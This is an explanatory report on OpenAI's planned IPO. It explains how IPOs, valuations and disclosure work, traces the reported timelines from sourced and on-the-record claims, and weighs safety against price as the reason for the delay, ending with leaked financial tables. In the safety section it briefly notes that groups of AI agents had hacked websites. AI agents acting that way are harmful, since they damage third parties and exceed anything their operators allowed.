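# OpenAI's plan to go public at a valuation of up to $1 trillion

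## OpenAI and how a company sells shares to the public

OpenAI is the American company that makes ChatGPT. The $1 trillion figure comes from Reuters' *Exclusive-OpenAI lays groundwork for juggernaut IPO at up to $1 trillion valuation* (2025), published on 29 October, in which unnamed people described plans for an initial public offering (IPO), a company's first sale of shares to the general public. Reuters repeated the figure on 20 February 2026. On 8 June, OpenAI announced in *Confidential submission of draft S-1 to the SEC* (2026) that it had sent draft IPO papers to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator. In September, The Information's *OpenAI’s Next Round* reported that chief executive Sam Altman had ruled out an IPO in 2026. By 1 December, the expected date had moved to the first half of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half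 of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026). OpenAI had not gone public by 6 December 2026.

OpenAI trains large AI models and sells access to them through ChatGPT subscriptions, tools for software developers, and products for businesses and governments. It also sells advertising. Its president, Greg Brockman, told a conference in November that most of the revenue now comes from business customers (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027*). The company began in 2015 as a nonprofit, and the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation still controls it. Reuters reported that after a restructuring in October 2025, the Foundation held 26% of the for-profit company and Microsoft held about 27%.

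### From hiring banks to the first day of trading

US law forbids a company to offer or sell shares unless it has registered the sale with the SEC or an exemption applies. OpenAI has so far raised money under exemptions, by selling new shares to selected investors in private rounds. An IPO is a registered sale open to anyone. It usually takes several months from start to finish, according to the brokerage Charles Schwab.

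The company first hires investment banks as underwriters. They investigate its business, help write the filings, advise on the price and find buyers.

The company, its banks and its lawyers then write the registration statement, normally on the SEC's Form S-1. Most of it is the prospectus, which is meant to help investors decide whether to buy. According to the SEC's *Updated Investor Bulletin*, a prospectus covers the business and its main suppliers and customers, the risks that management sees, significant lawsuits, the planned use of the money, and the gap between the IPO price and what earlier shareholders paid. It also contains audited accounts. Companies with less than $1.235 billion in revenue can provide only two years of accounts, but OpenAI's revenue is far higher, so it would have to provide three.

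The company may send this document to the SEC as a confidential draft, which the public does not see at first. SEC staff comment on the draft and the company revises it. Morningstar's *OpenAI Joins the Mega-AI Lab IPO Race, but Timing Is Uncertain* notes that this lets a company deal with the regulator's objections early and then choose when to list based on market conditions. A draft also commits the company to very little. Under the staff answers in the SEC's *Voluntary Submission of Draft Registration Statements* (2024), nobody has to sign it, no registration fee is due, and it does not legally count as a filing. OpenAI's June submission is therefore good evidence that the company wanted to be able to list, but fairly weak evidence that it was about to. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Starts IPO Process With Confidential SEC Filing* (2026) pointed out at the time that the public still had no share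 price, fundraising target, revenue breakdown or formal list of risks.

(Announcing a confidential draft is allowed, within limits. OpenAI used Rule 135, which permits a bare notice that an offering may come. The SEC warns that such a notice may affect whether it can withhold the draft from someone who asks for it under the Freedom of Information Act.)

The SEC checks a company's disclosure. Its staff look for statements that conflict with the rules or leave something important unclear, and they hold the document back if they have reason to think it is materially incomplete or inaccurate. They do not judge whether the company is a good investment or whether the price makes sense, so they would have no ground to object to a company seeking a $1 trillion valuation on almost no revenue, as long as it disclosed this clearly.

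The company must file its S-1 publicly at least 15 days before the roadshow, when executives and banks pitch the shares to large investors. It must also release the first confidential draft and every amendment at the same time, so outsiders can see what changed. The SEC widened access to confidential review in 2025 but kept the 15-day requirement, according to the accounting firm Grant Thornton. Until OpenAI's public S-1 appears, its IPO is therefore at least 15 days and a roadshow away, even if news reports suggest it is closer.

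During the roadshow, investors tell the banks how many shares they would like and at what price, and the banks compile these orders into an order book. Once the company has resolved the SEC staff's comments, the SEC declares the registration effective. The company sets the price on the banks' advice, usually the evening before trading starts.

The IPO price is an estimate that the company and its banks negotiate, and their interests differ. The company wants a high price. The banks do too, because their fee is typically a percentage of it, but they also have to sell every share, and to clients they will need again for the next IPO. A somewhat low price makes the shares easier to sell, but it also gives those clients a first-day gain that the company might have kept by charging more.

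Most of the shares in an IPO go to institutions and wealthy clients of the banks. Everybody else buys on the exchange from the first trading day, at the market price. Generally only the shares sold in the IPO can be traded that day, so there may be far fewer shares than buyers want, and that alone can push the price up sharply. The first-day price is therefore a poor guide to what the whole company would sell for.

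To guard against a falling price, the banks have the over-allotment option, or "greenshoe", which lets them sell extra shares, commonly up to 15% more than the basic offering. Suppose the offering is 1,000 shares at $10 and the banks sell 1,150. They now owe buyers 150 shares that they do not have. If the price drops to $9, they buy the 150 on the exchange for $1,350, which helps to hold the price up. If it rises to $12, buying on the exchange would cost them $1,800, so they use the option instead and take 150 new shares from the company at the offering price, less their fee. The company then raises more money, but the banks no longer need to buy shares on the exchange. The second outcome followed the November 2026 IPO of Anthropic, the rival AI developer that makes Claude. EconoTimes reported that the option covered 147 million shares and that its full exercise added to Anthropic's proceeds.

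Founders, staff and early investors mostly have to wait to sell their shares because they sign a lock-up, an agreement not to sell for a set time after the IPO. The usual term is 180 days, according to the SEC. The lock-up is a contract with the banks and not a legal requirement, though the prospectus must disclose its terms. Without one, insiders could sell large numbers of shares in the first week, which could also weaken other investors' confidence. The law firm Cooley (2025) notes that the 180-day term used to be close to universal but that recent agreements vary more. When a lock-up ends, the number of shares for sale can jump, and the price often starts to fall beforehand because investors can see the date in the prospectus.

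### Valuation, before and after the money

A valuation is the price of one share multiplied by the number of shares. Take a company with 100 shares that sells 6 new ones at $10 each:

- Pre-money valuation: 100 × $10 = $1,000
- New money raised: 6 × $10 = $60
- Post-money valuation: 106 × $10 = $1,060
- Fraction sold: 6 ÷ 106 = 5.7%

The company now has an extra $60 in the bank. Its $1,060 valuation is an estimate that assumes every share is worth the $10 that the latest buyers paid. If the shares trade at $12 the next day, the valuation rises to $1,272, but the company receives no more money.

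The plan that Reuters described would raise at least $60 billion at a valuation of up to $1 trillion. Reuters did not say whether the $1 trillion was pre-money or post-money, but the difference here is small. New shareholders would own 5.7% of the company if it was pre-money and 6% if it was post-money. The distinction matters much more in private rounds, where the new money can be a tenth of the total or more. OpenAI's existing owners would keep about 94% of the company, most of it presumably under lock-up at first.

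Headlines tend to use "valuation" both for prices investors have paid and for prices a company is only seeking or discussing. The $852 billion at which investors last valued OpenAI before its June filing was a post-money valuation from a completed round. The $1.25 trillion that OpenAI was seeking from private investors in December 2026 was an asking price. EconoTimes reported that the company had lowered the price from at least $1.4 trillion when interest fell short, and that the round was still open. The $1 trillion reported by Reuters was less firm than either, a possible upper figure from early talks.

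### Revenue, losses and cash

Suppose that the same small company took in $40 from customers over the past year, and $5 of it in the latest month.

Its annualized revenue, or run rate, is $5 × 12 = $60. For a fast-growing company, this is arguably a fairer measure than last year's $40, but it assumes that the latest month's revenue will repeat for eleven more months. Companies also calculate run rate differently. *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026) reports that OpenAI adds its income from active subscriptions to a yearly projection of what customers will spend on usage, so part of its run rate is a forecast.

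Sales through partners also complicate revenue figures, because a company can report them gross or net. If a customer pays $10 to a partner that resells the product and keeps $2, gross revenue is $10 and net revenue is $8. Two companies with identical businesses can therefore report quite different revenue, and comparing them means little without knowing which figure each uses.

The operating loss is what remains when the costs of running the business exceed revenue: $40 − $65 = −$25, a loss of $25.

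Cash burn is the cash that the company uses up beyond what it takes in, and it can be well above or below the operating loss. Suppose $10 of the $65 in costs was pay in the form of shares. That pay used no cash, so the burn is $25 − $10 = $15. Now suppose the company also paid $20 for servers, a cost that its accounts will spread over later years. The burn rises to $15 + $20 = $35, while this year's operating loss hardly changes. The difference matters for an AI developer because it spends enormous sums on chips and data centers. Burn also determines how long the money lasts. At $35 a year, the $60 from the share sale would last about 20 months.

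The revenue multiple is the valuation divided by yearly revenue. Here it is $1,060 ÷ $40 = 26.5, or $1,060 ÷ $60 = 17.7 on annualized revenue, and a seller will prefer to quote the lower one. OpenAI's multiple at a $1 trillion valuation has fallen by more than half in a year. When Reuters first reported the $1 trillion figure, the company expected to end 2025 with annualized revenue of about $20 billion, which makes a multiple of about 50. At the end of November 2026, annualized revenue was $50 billion, Landymore reported, citing *The Wall Street Journal*. That lowers the multiple to 20.

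### What a listed company has to publish

An unlisted company can keep nearly all of these numbers private. When it sells shares under an exemption, it may only have to file a brief notice on Form D, and the SEC requires no filing for shares issued to staff under the exemption for employee benefit plans. A private company with more than $10 million in assets must start reporting once a class of its shares has 2,000 holders of record, or 500 who are not "accredited" (roughly, not wealthy or professional investors). But it can leave people who received their shares as pay out of the count, so a company can be worth hundreds of billions of dollars and still publish no accounts.

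Going public would require OpenAI to disclose information it can now keep private. According to the SEC's *Exchange Act Reporting and Registration* (2024), a public company files an annual report on Form 10-K and quarterly reports on Form 10-Q, and its chief executive and chief financial officer must personally certify the financial information in them. It must also report certain events on Form 8-K, often within four business days. These include the departure of a director or top executive, a change to the company's charter, and the signing or ending of a major contract, with a copy of the contract attached. Outsiders now learn about OpenAI's quarterly losses and computing deals mostly from leaks and company announcements. After an IPO, they would get certified figures on a fixed schedule and probably the text of some of the deals.

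How often investors would receive reports from OpenAI is a little uncertain. In May 2026 the SEC proposed letting companies report every six months instead of every three, and a newly public company would make its choice on the cover of its registration statement. A companion proposal would give new US registrants of any size lighter requirements for at least five years, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Quarterly SEC Round-Up*. Half-yearly reporting was still a proposal in late November, when Wharton professors argued in Knowledge at Wharton's *How Would Semi-Annual Reporting Affect Firms, Investors, and Capital Formation?* (2026) that the SEC had overstated its benefits and understated its harms. If the rule passes before OpenAI lists, investors could wait six months between reports on a fast-changing business.

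## What sources told reporters and what OpenAI said on the record

OpenAI has not published an S-1, so outsiders know its IPO plans mainly from unnamed sources who spoke to reporters. These sources supplied nearly all the figures and most of the dates. The company and its executives have said much less in public.

### The October 2025 report

Reuters' *OpenAI lays groundwork for juggernaut IPO at up to $1 trillion valuation* attributes the $1 trillion figure to three people it describes only as familiar with the matter, who could be executives, bankers, investors or lawyers. They said OpenAI had looked at raising $60 billion at the low end, and that the amount would probably be higher. Some of them said it was considering filing with regulators as soon as the second half of 2026. They also warned that the talks were early, and that the figures and timing could change with the company's growth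 and market conditions.

The sources told Reuters that Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, had told some associates that the company was aiming to list in 2027, so Reuters learned of her private remark second-hand. Some advisers expected an earlier listing, around late 2026.

Reuters also quoted two on-the-record statements. An OpenAI spokesperson said that an IPO was not the company's focus and that it "could not possibly have set a date". On a livestream the day before, Altman had called an IPO "the most likely path for us, given the capital needs that we'll have". A company can expect to go public and prepare for it without having set a date, so these statements and the sources' account could all be true. The spokesperson ruled out a fixed date, which the sources had not claimed, but did not dispute the preparations or the $1 trillion valuation.

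The second Reuters story, *OpenAI expects compute spend of around $600 billion through 2030, source says* (20 February 2026), adds no evidence for the $1 trillion figure. Babu and Rooprai were writing about computing costs, and their one source spoke about those. The $1 trillion appears in a single background clause with no source of its own, so the two Reuters stories count as one independent report of the figure.

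In October 2025, $1 trillion was twice OpenAI's latest valuation of $500 billion. In February, it was only a fifth higher than the valuation of about $830 billion that investors were negotiating for a private round.

### What Friar said in public

In public, Friar was much cooler about an IPO than in the remark that Reuters reported. At the Dublin Tech Summit, she had said only that OpenAI's new structure kept a listing possible, depending on the company's strategy and market sentiment (Jain, *OpenAI CFO Says ChatGPT-Maker's New Structure Keeps The Door Open*). On 5 November 2025, a week after the Reuters story, she told a *Wall Street Journal* conference that an "IPO is not on the cards right now" (NDTV, *IPO Not On The Cards*). She put it more bluntly in the same appearance: "We're not getting ready for an IPO" (SFist, 2025). She also said that the October restructuring did not signal an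 imminent listing, Deccan Herald reported.

Friar's statement is hard to reconcile with three people saying that OpenAI was laying the groundwork. Perhaps they meant early conversations with advisers, while Friar meant the formal work of audits and drafting. She also limited her statement to "right now." Still, it was a poor guide to what OpenAI would do next. *The Wall Street Journal* reported talks with banks less than three months after she spoke, and OpenAI submitted its draft S-1 seven months after she spoke.

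In December 2025 Altman told the podcast *Big Technology* that he was "0%" excited about running a public company and did not know whether OpenAI would list in 2026. According to Fortune (2025), he also said it was "wonderful to be a private company", though OpenAI needed a lot of capital.

By April 2026 Friar had told CNBC that OpenAI might reserve some of its IPO shares for small investors, according to Business Today's *OpenAI IPO strategy to include retail investors, says CFO Sarah Friar* (2026).

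### How the target moved from 2026 to 2027

In January 2026 *The Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI was preparing to list in the fourth quarter of the year. The Decoder's *OpenAI planning IPO for late 2026, fears Anthropic might go public first* relays the Journal's report that the company was holding informal talks with banks and that its executives worried Anthropic might list first. OpenAI had also hired Ajmere Dale as chief accounting officer and Cynthia Gaylor to handle investor relations. Outsiders can check these hires, which makes them useful evidence that OpenAI was preparing to list, although a company of its size might want a chief accounting officer anyway. OpenAI did not immediately respond when Fortune (2026) asked about the report.

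The worry about Anthropic made commercial sense. Lise Buyer, the founder of an IPO advisory firm, explained in Morningstar's *What Happens if OpenAI Delays Its IPO to 2027?* that the first company to list can shape which businesses investors compare it with and which measures of success they use. Anthropic listed first, in November.

On 5 April, The Information reported that Altman and Friar disagreed about when OpenAI should go public. Altman wanted to list as soon as the fourth quarter, while Friar had suggested internally that the company might not be ready in 2026. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Leaders At Odds Over IPO Plans* attributes the account of Friar's view to a single source who had spoken with her. Zitron, who writes a newsletter critical of the AI industry, cites the original report as saying that she was concerned about the procedural and organizational work still to do and the risk from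 the company's spending commitments. He adds that she stopped reporting to Altman in August 2025.

The account of a quarrel rests on only one source, which is weak evidence. It does agree with what Reuters had heard in October, that Friar had 2027 in mind, though the same person may have spoken to both outlets. Altman and Friar jointly denied any friction. In a note of 28 April, the financial data firm PitchBook (2026) called their denial more informative than OpenAI's revenue miss. That reads too much into the denial, since executives would deny friction whether or not it existed. PitchBook more usefully forecast that a realistic IPO would come in mid- to late 2027, because investors would want several more quarters of results before trusting a company with $1.15 trillion of infrastructure obligations.

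On 8 June, OpenAI announced that it had submitted its draft S-1, explaining that it expected the news to leak. It said it had not decided when to go public and might wait a while, because there were "things we want to do that are likely easier as a private company", but that the draft gave it the option to move sooner. It did not say what those things were.

In a Slack message to staff that day, which The Information obtained, Altman said he expected OpenAI to go public "within the next year", according to Bloomberg Law's *Altman Sees OpenAI Going Public Within the Next Year* (2026). He also gave a reason to wait that was unrelated to the stock market. If OpenAI's AI might soon start building better AI by itself, known as recursive self-improvement, a faster takeoff would make delay more attractive, according to The Standard's *OpenAI expects to go public within the next year*. He wrote that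 the world might change in surprising ways and that "there might be good reasons to be a private company during that time", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's IPO slips as Altman tells staff to expect a public offering*. Altman's own words are better evidence than a source's paraphrase, though he must have known that a message to the whole staff could reach reporters.

The biggest change came on 25 June, when *The New York Times* reported that OpenAI was leaning toward listing in 2027. The newspaper cited three people involved in the discussions, according to The Decoder's *Altman won't go public for less than $1 trillion*. OpenAI had hired bankers and lawyers with the aim of listing in the third or fourth quarter of 2026. Its advisers now gave Altman a choice between waiting until 2027 to list at $1 trillion and listing sooner for less. He reportedly answered that any cut to the $1 trillion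 was a "nonstarter" (Quartz, 2026). The advisers pointed to volatile technology stocks, the fall in SpaceX's shares after its IPO that month, and doubts about whether small investors would buy at that price. Bloomberg reported the same day that OpenAI was considering a delay because of volatile technology stocks, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Weighs Delay of IPO as Tech Stock Volatility Rattles Advisers* (2026).

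By June, Altman would reportedly accept no less than $1 trillion, the figure given in October 2025 as the most OpenAI might be worth at an IPO. The *Times* compared it with a private valuation of $730 billion, which leaves out the $122 billion that OpenAI raised in March. The valuation including that money was $852 billion, and $1 trillion is about 17% more.

(News of this kind multiplies quickly. Quartz filled out its account with Friar's 2027 target, "according to Reuters", and did not mention that the remark was eight months old. A reader could easily take it for fresh support.)

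*OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to chase $1tn* (Dina, 2026) cites a CNBC report that OpenAI had still not set a date or held pre-IPO meetings with investors. In July, PitchBook (2026) separated confirmed facts from reported claims, and on timing it could confirm only that OpenAI had not committed to a date.

On 19 August Friar told a staff meeting that OpenAI "will be a public company in 2027". She said it could list sooner if "our business continues to inflect", according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI CFO Tells Employees Public Debut Coming by 2027* (2026). She called the IPO "another fundraise" and said the money raised in March gave the company flexibility. Gizmodo quotes her as saying it was fine if Anthropic went first because "we are running our own race". Friar was speaking in private and CNBC got her words from two unnamed people, so her comment did not put the timing on the record, although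 *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says* (Dina, 2026) says it did.

In an on-the-record interview with *Fortune* on 11 September, Altman was asked whether a 2026 listing was ruled out and answered, "I would say not 2026" (Ma, 2026, *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*). On 4 November, Greg Brockman said publicly that he expected OpenAI to be ready in 2027, and he said yes when the interviewer asked whether it could list that year. Kitson adds that OpenAI wanted new private money partly in case the 2027 listing was delayed.

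*OpenAI Struggles to Close $20 Billion Funding Round as Investors Balk* (Faisal, 2026) summarizes a 1 December *Financial Times* report that narrowed the date to the first half of 2027. EconoTimes and others called this a delay. It is a delay from the 2026 plan, but not from anything Friar, Altman or Brockman had said since August. It also roughly matches the timing Altman gave his staff on 8 June, which was "within the next year".

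| Date | Claim | Source | Outcome by 6 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 Oct 2025 | An IPO is the "most likely path" | Altman, in public | OpenAI submitted a draft S-1 in June 2026 |
| 29 Oct 2025 | Valuation of up to $1 trillion, at least $60 billion raised | Three unnamed people, Reuters | Open |
| 29 Oct 2025 | Filing as soon as the second half of 2026 | Some of the same people | Confidential draft came slightly earlier, in June; no public filing yet |
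| 29 Oct 2025 | Friar is aiming for 2027 | The same people, on her private remarks | Open; later statements agree with it |
| 29 Oct 2025 | Listing around late 2026 | Some advisers, according to Reuters | Altman ruled it out in September |
| 5 Nov 2025 | An IPO is "not on the cards right now" | Friar, in public | Draft S-1 followed seven months later |
| Jan 2026 | Listing in the fourth quarter of 2026 | *The Wall Street Journal*, via The Decoder | Altman ruled it out in September |
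| Jan 2026 | Executives fear that Anthropic will list first | The same report | Anthropic listed in November |
| 5 Apr 2026 | Friar doubts that OpenAI will be ready in 2026 | One unnamed person, The Information, via PYMNTS | No 2026 listing; she and Altman denied friction |
| 8 Jun 2026 | Timing undecided, "may be a while" | OpenAI, in public | Correct so far |
| 8 Jun 2026 | Listing "within the next year" | Altman's message to staff, via Bloomberg Law | Open until June 2027 |
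| 25 Jun 2026 | Leaning toward 2027; Altman refuses less than $1 trillion | Three unnamed people, *The New York Times*, via The Decoder | The delay happened; OpenAI has not confirmed the refusal |
| 19 Aug 2026 | Listing in 2027 or sooner | Friar to staff, two unnamed people, CNBC, via PYMNTS | 2027 open; Altman ruled out "sooner" |
| 11 Sep 2026 | No listing in 2026 | Altman, in public | Holds so far |
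| 4 Nov 2026 | Ready to list in 2027 | Brockman, in public | Open |
| 1 Dec 2026 | Listing in the first half of 2027 | *Financial Times*, via Faisal | Open |

The unnamed sources were right that OpenAI was preparing an IPO while its finance chief, Sarah Friar, was publicly denying it. They were less accurate about dates, and every report of a 2026 listing has proved wrong. The date that has held up best is the one Friar reportedly gave associates in 2025.

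### Safety or price

Altman and the unnamed advisers explain the delay differently. Altman told *Fortune* that "given everything happening with safety", this was "an ill-advised moment to go public". Three days earlier, a researcher had resigned from Anthropic, accusing it and OpenAI of acting irresponsibly, and groups of AI agents had recently hacked websites. Altman said that OpenAI had work to do on safety and alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend), and on how companies and governments could cooperate. He suggested this might be easier as a private company, because OpenAI had to be able to make decisions that were not obviously good for its shareholders. According to the *Times*, the advisers' explanation was that the market would not support a $1 trillion valuation in 2026 and that Altman would not accept less.

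If safety was the real reason for the delay, OpenAI should have raised the concern internally before its plans changed. It should also keep waiting until something about safety improves, even if investors offer the price it wants. If price was the reason, the plans should have changed when markets weakened, and OpenAI should go public sooner if investors offer enough, whether or not safety has improved.

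The order of events makes price the more likely reason for the delay. Reports that OpenAI was leaning toward going public in 2027 came about a week after SpaceX's shares began to fall. That was eleven weeks before Altman's interview, so the alarm of early September cannot have started the delay.

Altman wrote his 8 June message before SpaceX's shares peaked, so he already had a reason to wait before market conditions added another. In the published quotations, he discusses self-improving AI and the advantages of staying private while the world changes, but he doesn't mention safety. His comments would also make sense if he were thinking only about price, because an owner who expects the company's technology to improve dramatically soon has good reason not to sell shares now.

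The best evidence for Altman's account comes from the days after his interview. *OpenAI eyes a private round at a $1.5tn valuation* (Dina, 2026) reported that private investors had offered to value OpenAI at $1.2 trillion. Altman had just ruled out going public in 2026 even though he seemed able to get a $1 trillion valuation, which suggests that he wasn't waiting only for that.

This is relevant evidence, but it is not conclusive. OpenAI by then thought it was worth $1.5 trillion, so it and the investors still disagreed about its valuation, though at a higher level. Private investors are also a small group who can negotiate special protections, and they were discussing a round of about $30 billion, half the size of the smallest IPO Reuters had described. Their offer therefore does not show that the public would have paid the same. Little of the year remained, and The Information, reporting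 the same talks, implied that few people still expected a 2026 listing when Altman ruled it out.

Nobody has shown that public investors would refuse to buy OpenAI shares at a $1 trillion valuation. OpenAI has held no roadshow, and as of late June it had not sounded out investors. The advisers gave Altman a forecast. The closest thing to a refusal is the trouble OpenAI had filling its private round in the autumn, when it sought a valuation of $1.25 trillion or more. Two investors told the *Financial Times* that OpenAI might have to list below $1.25 trillion unless the mood improved, but that could still leave it above $1 trillion.

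Much of the remaining evidence fits both accounts. OpenAI would have stayed private through 2026 under either one, and raised private money to fund itself. Its remark about things that are easier to do as a private company could refer to pausing a risky model or to running up losses out of public view. Anthropic's IPO shows that the September alarm did not stop every frontier AI developer from listing, but it is weak evidence of Altman's reasons, since two companies can weigh the same risk differently.

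The two explanations also overlap. Public fear of AI can lead to regulation, and a company that promises to slow down may earn less, so investors who take safety worries seriously may pay less for the shares. An executive who cared only about the share price could therefore have sincerely called September an ill-advised moment.

A third possibility is that OpenAI was not ready. Friar reportedly held this view in April, before SpaceX listed and before the September alarm. It fits Altman's comment that OpenAI would list when the business was ready, and Brockman's use of the word "ready" in November. The direct evidence is weak because it comes from one unnamed person, but this explanation would account for why the date kept settling on 2027 while the reasons given for it changed.

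### Why people said what they said

Altman had an obvious motive to talk about safety instead of price. OpenAI was about to negotiate with private investors, and admitting that the stock market might not value it at $1 trillion would have weakened its position. Garfinkle (2026), in *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027*, called the safety fears valid but wondered whether it was easier to discuss an apocalyptic future than present concerns. The suspicion is fair, but it does not show that Altman was insincere.

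Banks advising on an IPO earn their fee when the shares sell, so their advice to wait is more believable because it costs them money in the short run. But a failed IPO would hurt them more than a late one, and they could tell a newspaper that the price looks too high to press a stubborn client to lower it. Bankers also focus on markets and may have little part in discussions of safety. If bankers were among the *Times*' sources, their omission of a safety reason means less than a board member's would.

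Investors who talk to reporters also have money at stake. Talk of a lower price helps those still deciding whether to buy and hurts those who already own shares, and Faisal's summary does not make clear whether the two investors already owned shares. The sums can be very large. SoftBank, one of OpenAI's biggest backers, had borrowed $40 billion, due in March 2027, to fund its commitments, and its shares fell by more than 12% after the June reports of a delay, according to Quartz.

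Securities law limits what OpenAI itself can say. The SEC reads the ban on offering unregistered shares as covering publicity that stirs up interest in them, and OpenAI's confidential draft does not lift the ban. If Altman told an interviewer that the shares would be a bargain at $1 trillion, the SEC could delay the IPO, and people who bought shares in it might be able to demand their money back. He runs much less risk by explaining why OpenAI is not listing. The public record is therefore bound to contain more reasons for waiting than arguments about price, so Altman's silence on price in September is weak evidence that price did not matter.

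But the law does not explain all of OpenAI's vagueness. OpenAI made its June announcement under Rule 135, which allows a company to give the expected timing and the amount of securities on offer, but it gave neither. The law also lets companies sound out large institutions privately before they file publicly. Friar also discussed small investors' share of the IPO in a CNBC interview two months before OpenAI submitted its draft.

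On the whole, price and readiness explain the turn toward 2027 better than safety does, because the turn came before the September safety alarm. Safety may well have strengthened Altman's decision that month to rule out 2026, but by then the decision was probably mostly made. His explanation will also be hard to test, because he named no safety condition that OpenAI must meet before it lists. The drafts that OpenAI must release with its public S-1 may help a little, because if it stopped revising them in late June, the September alarm did not halt the work.

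## OpenAI's accounts: revenue, losses and computing bills

In October 2025, Altman said an IPO was the most likely path for OpenAI because of its need for capital. OpenAI has not published its accounts, so outsiders must estimate that need from leaks. The best leak is a set of audited financial statements for 2024 and 2025. Zitron reported their main figures in June 2026 in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*, and the *Financial Times* verified them.

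The figures for 2026 are less solid. OpenAI gave results to its investors, and reporters either saw the documents or heard about them from people who had. *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026) combines several newspapers' reports on the second and third quarters. A July note for PitchBook, *OpenAI* (Rolfes, 2026), gives first-quarter figures.

| Period | Measure | Amount | Kind of evidence |
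|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Revenue | $3.7 billion | Leaked audited accounts, Zitron |
| 2024 | Operating loss | $8.8 billion | Leaked audited accounts, Zitron |
| 2025 | Revenue | $13.1 billion | Leaked audited accounts, Zitron |
| 2025 | Total costs | $34 billion | Leaked audited accounts, Zitron |
| 2025 | Operating loss | $20.9 billion | Leaked audited accounts, Zitron |
| 2025 | Cash burn | $8 billion | Press report, one unnamed person, Babu and Rooprai |
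| First quarter 2026 | Revenue | $5.7 billion | Leaked documents, via Rolfes |
| First quarter 2026 | Cash burn | $3.7 billion | Leaked documents, via Rolfes |
| First half of 2026 | Revenue | About $2 billion a month | Company statement, via Rolfes |
| Second quarter 2026 | Revenue | $6.7 billion | Press report, via Dina |
| Second quarter 2026 | Operating loss without staff shares | $10.1 billion | Leaked investor documents, via Dina |
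| Third quarter 2026 | Revenue | $10 billion | Press reports, via Dina |
| Third quarter 2026 | Operating loss without staff shares | $10.9 billion | Leaked investor documents, via Dina |
| End of September 2026 | Annualized revenue | About $50 billion | Press reports, via Dina |
| End of November 2026 | Annualized revenue | About $50 billion | Press report, *The Wall Street Journal*, via Landymore |

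OpenAI has publicly stated only the $2 billion a month figure. The reports of $10 billion in third-quarter revenue all trace back to what OpenAI told its investors in the week of 10 November, so they are good evidence of the company's own figures but don't independently verify them. The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter* relied on one person. Bloomberg also relied on an unnamed source, who said OpenAI had shared the results on an investor call on 10 November, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). The *Journal* saw documents.

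### Why $70 billion became $50 billion

On 29 September 2026, *Scoop* (Mills, 2026) reported that OpenAI's annualized revenue was nearing $70 billion. Nine days later, the reported figure was $50 billion. *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (Mills, 2026) explained that the $70 billion figure applied Anthropic's accounting method to OpenAI's sales because investors wanted a number they could compare with Anthropic's.

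Anthropic reports sales through cloud partners gross and lists the partner's cut as an expense. OpenAI reports certain partner sales net of the partner's cut. Both methods comply with US accounting rules, and the choice depends on how each company sees its role in the sale, including who controls the customer relationship and who has to deliver the service.

The size of the correction is a little odd, though. According to KSL's *OpenAI's September annualized revenue nears $50 billion, less than previously indicated*, a Reuters story, Anthropic pays its cloud partners about 16% of what it earns through them. If OpenAI's partners also kept 16%, a $20 billion gap would require $125 billion of partner sales, far more than the $70 billion total. So either OpenAI's partners keep a much larger share, or OpenAI leaves out some of their sales. Reuters reported that OpenAI leaves out sales through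 Amazon's and Google's clouds, whereas Mills wrote that OpenAI counts its share of them. A published accounting policy would settle this. Reuters' source also said only that the comparison with Anthropic "mainly" explained the gap.

For estimating how much capital OpenAI needs, the correction changes nothing, because a partner's cut never reaches OpenAI's bank account under either method.

The $50 billion figure also implies an odd pattern of monthly revenue. If September brought in a twelfth of it, about $4.2 billion, and the quarter totaled $10 billion, then July and August averaged about $2.9 billion each. Monthly revenue would have jumped by more than 40% in September and then stayed flat through October and November. New models and price cuts could have caused a real jump. But part of OpenAI's run rate is a forecast, so a burst of activity in September could also have inflated the figure.

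### What OpenAI spent in 2025

OpenAI's audited accounts for 2025 show costs of $34 billion and an operating loss of nearly $21 billion. Babu and Rooprai reported in February that the company had revenue of $13 billion that year and "spent $8 billion", less than the $9 billion it had planned. Taken literally, those figures would mean a profit of $5 billion.

The three figures measure different things:

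- $34 billion is the total of all operating costs for the year.
- $20.9 billion is what remains of those costs after subtracting $13.1 billion of revenue.
- $8 billion is the year's cash burn. Rolfes labels it this way, and it is the only reading that makes sense next to the accounts.

That still leaves a gap of about $13 billion between the operating loss and the cash burn, which Rolfes calls largely noncash. Pay in shares is the most likely explanation, and unpaid bills are another possibility. OpenAI owed Microsoft $3.64 billion at the end of 2025, presumably in part for services already counted in the year's costs. Unlike pay in shares, a late bill only moves the cash payment into the next year, so the $8 billion burn may make 2025 look somewhat better than it was. That figure may also leave out spending on equipment and buildings, which Rolfes treats separately in his forecasts.

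Two other figures from 2025 cause confusion. The first is the net loss of $38.5 billion, which Zitron put at the top of his story. Most of it comes from a $41.55 billion charge connected with OpenAI's conversion to a for-profit company. Investors held rights that they could convert into shares, those rights became more valuable, and accounting rules treat the increase as a loss to the company. No cash left OpenAI. (The charge is larger than the net loss because the accounts assign part of the year's losses to other holders of stakes in the business.)

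The second is the net loss without the one-off charge, which a person familiar with the matter told the *Financial Times* would have been about $8 billion, according to Ars Technica's *Leaked financial docs show OpenAI is losing billions of dollars a year*. It matches the cash burn only by coincidence. The operating loss is the better guide to the business, because neither the one-off charge nor the division of losses between owners affects it.

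### Where the money goes

Zitron's documents divide the costs into four categories and show how much of each OpenAI paid to Microsoft, its main supplier of computing power and one of its largest shareholders.

| Cost, in billions of dollars | 2024 | 2025 | Part paid to Microsoft in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research and development | 7.81 | 19.18 | 10.59 |
| Cost of revenue | 2.65 | 7.50 | 6.05 |
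| Sales and marketing | 1.11 | 5.73 | 0.53 |
| General and administrative | 0.91 | 1.57 | 0.04 |
| Total | 12.48 | 33.98 | 17.21 |

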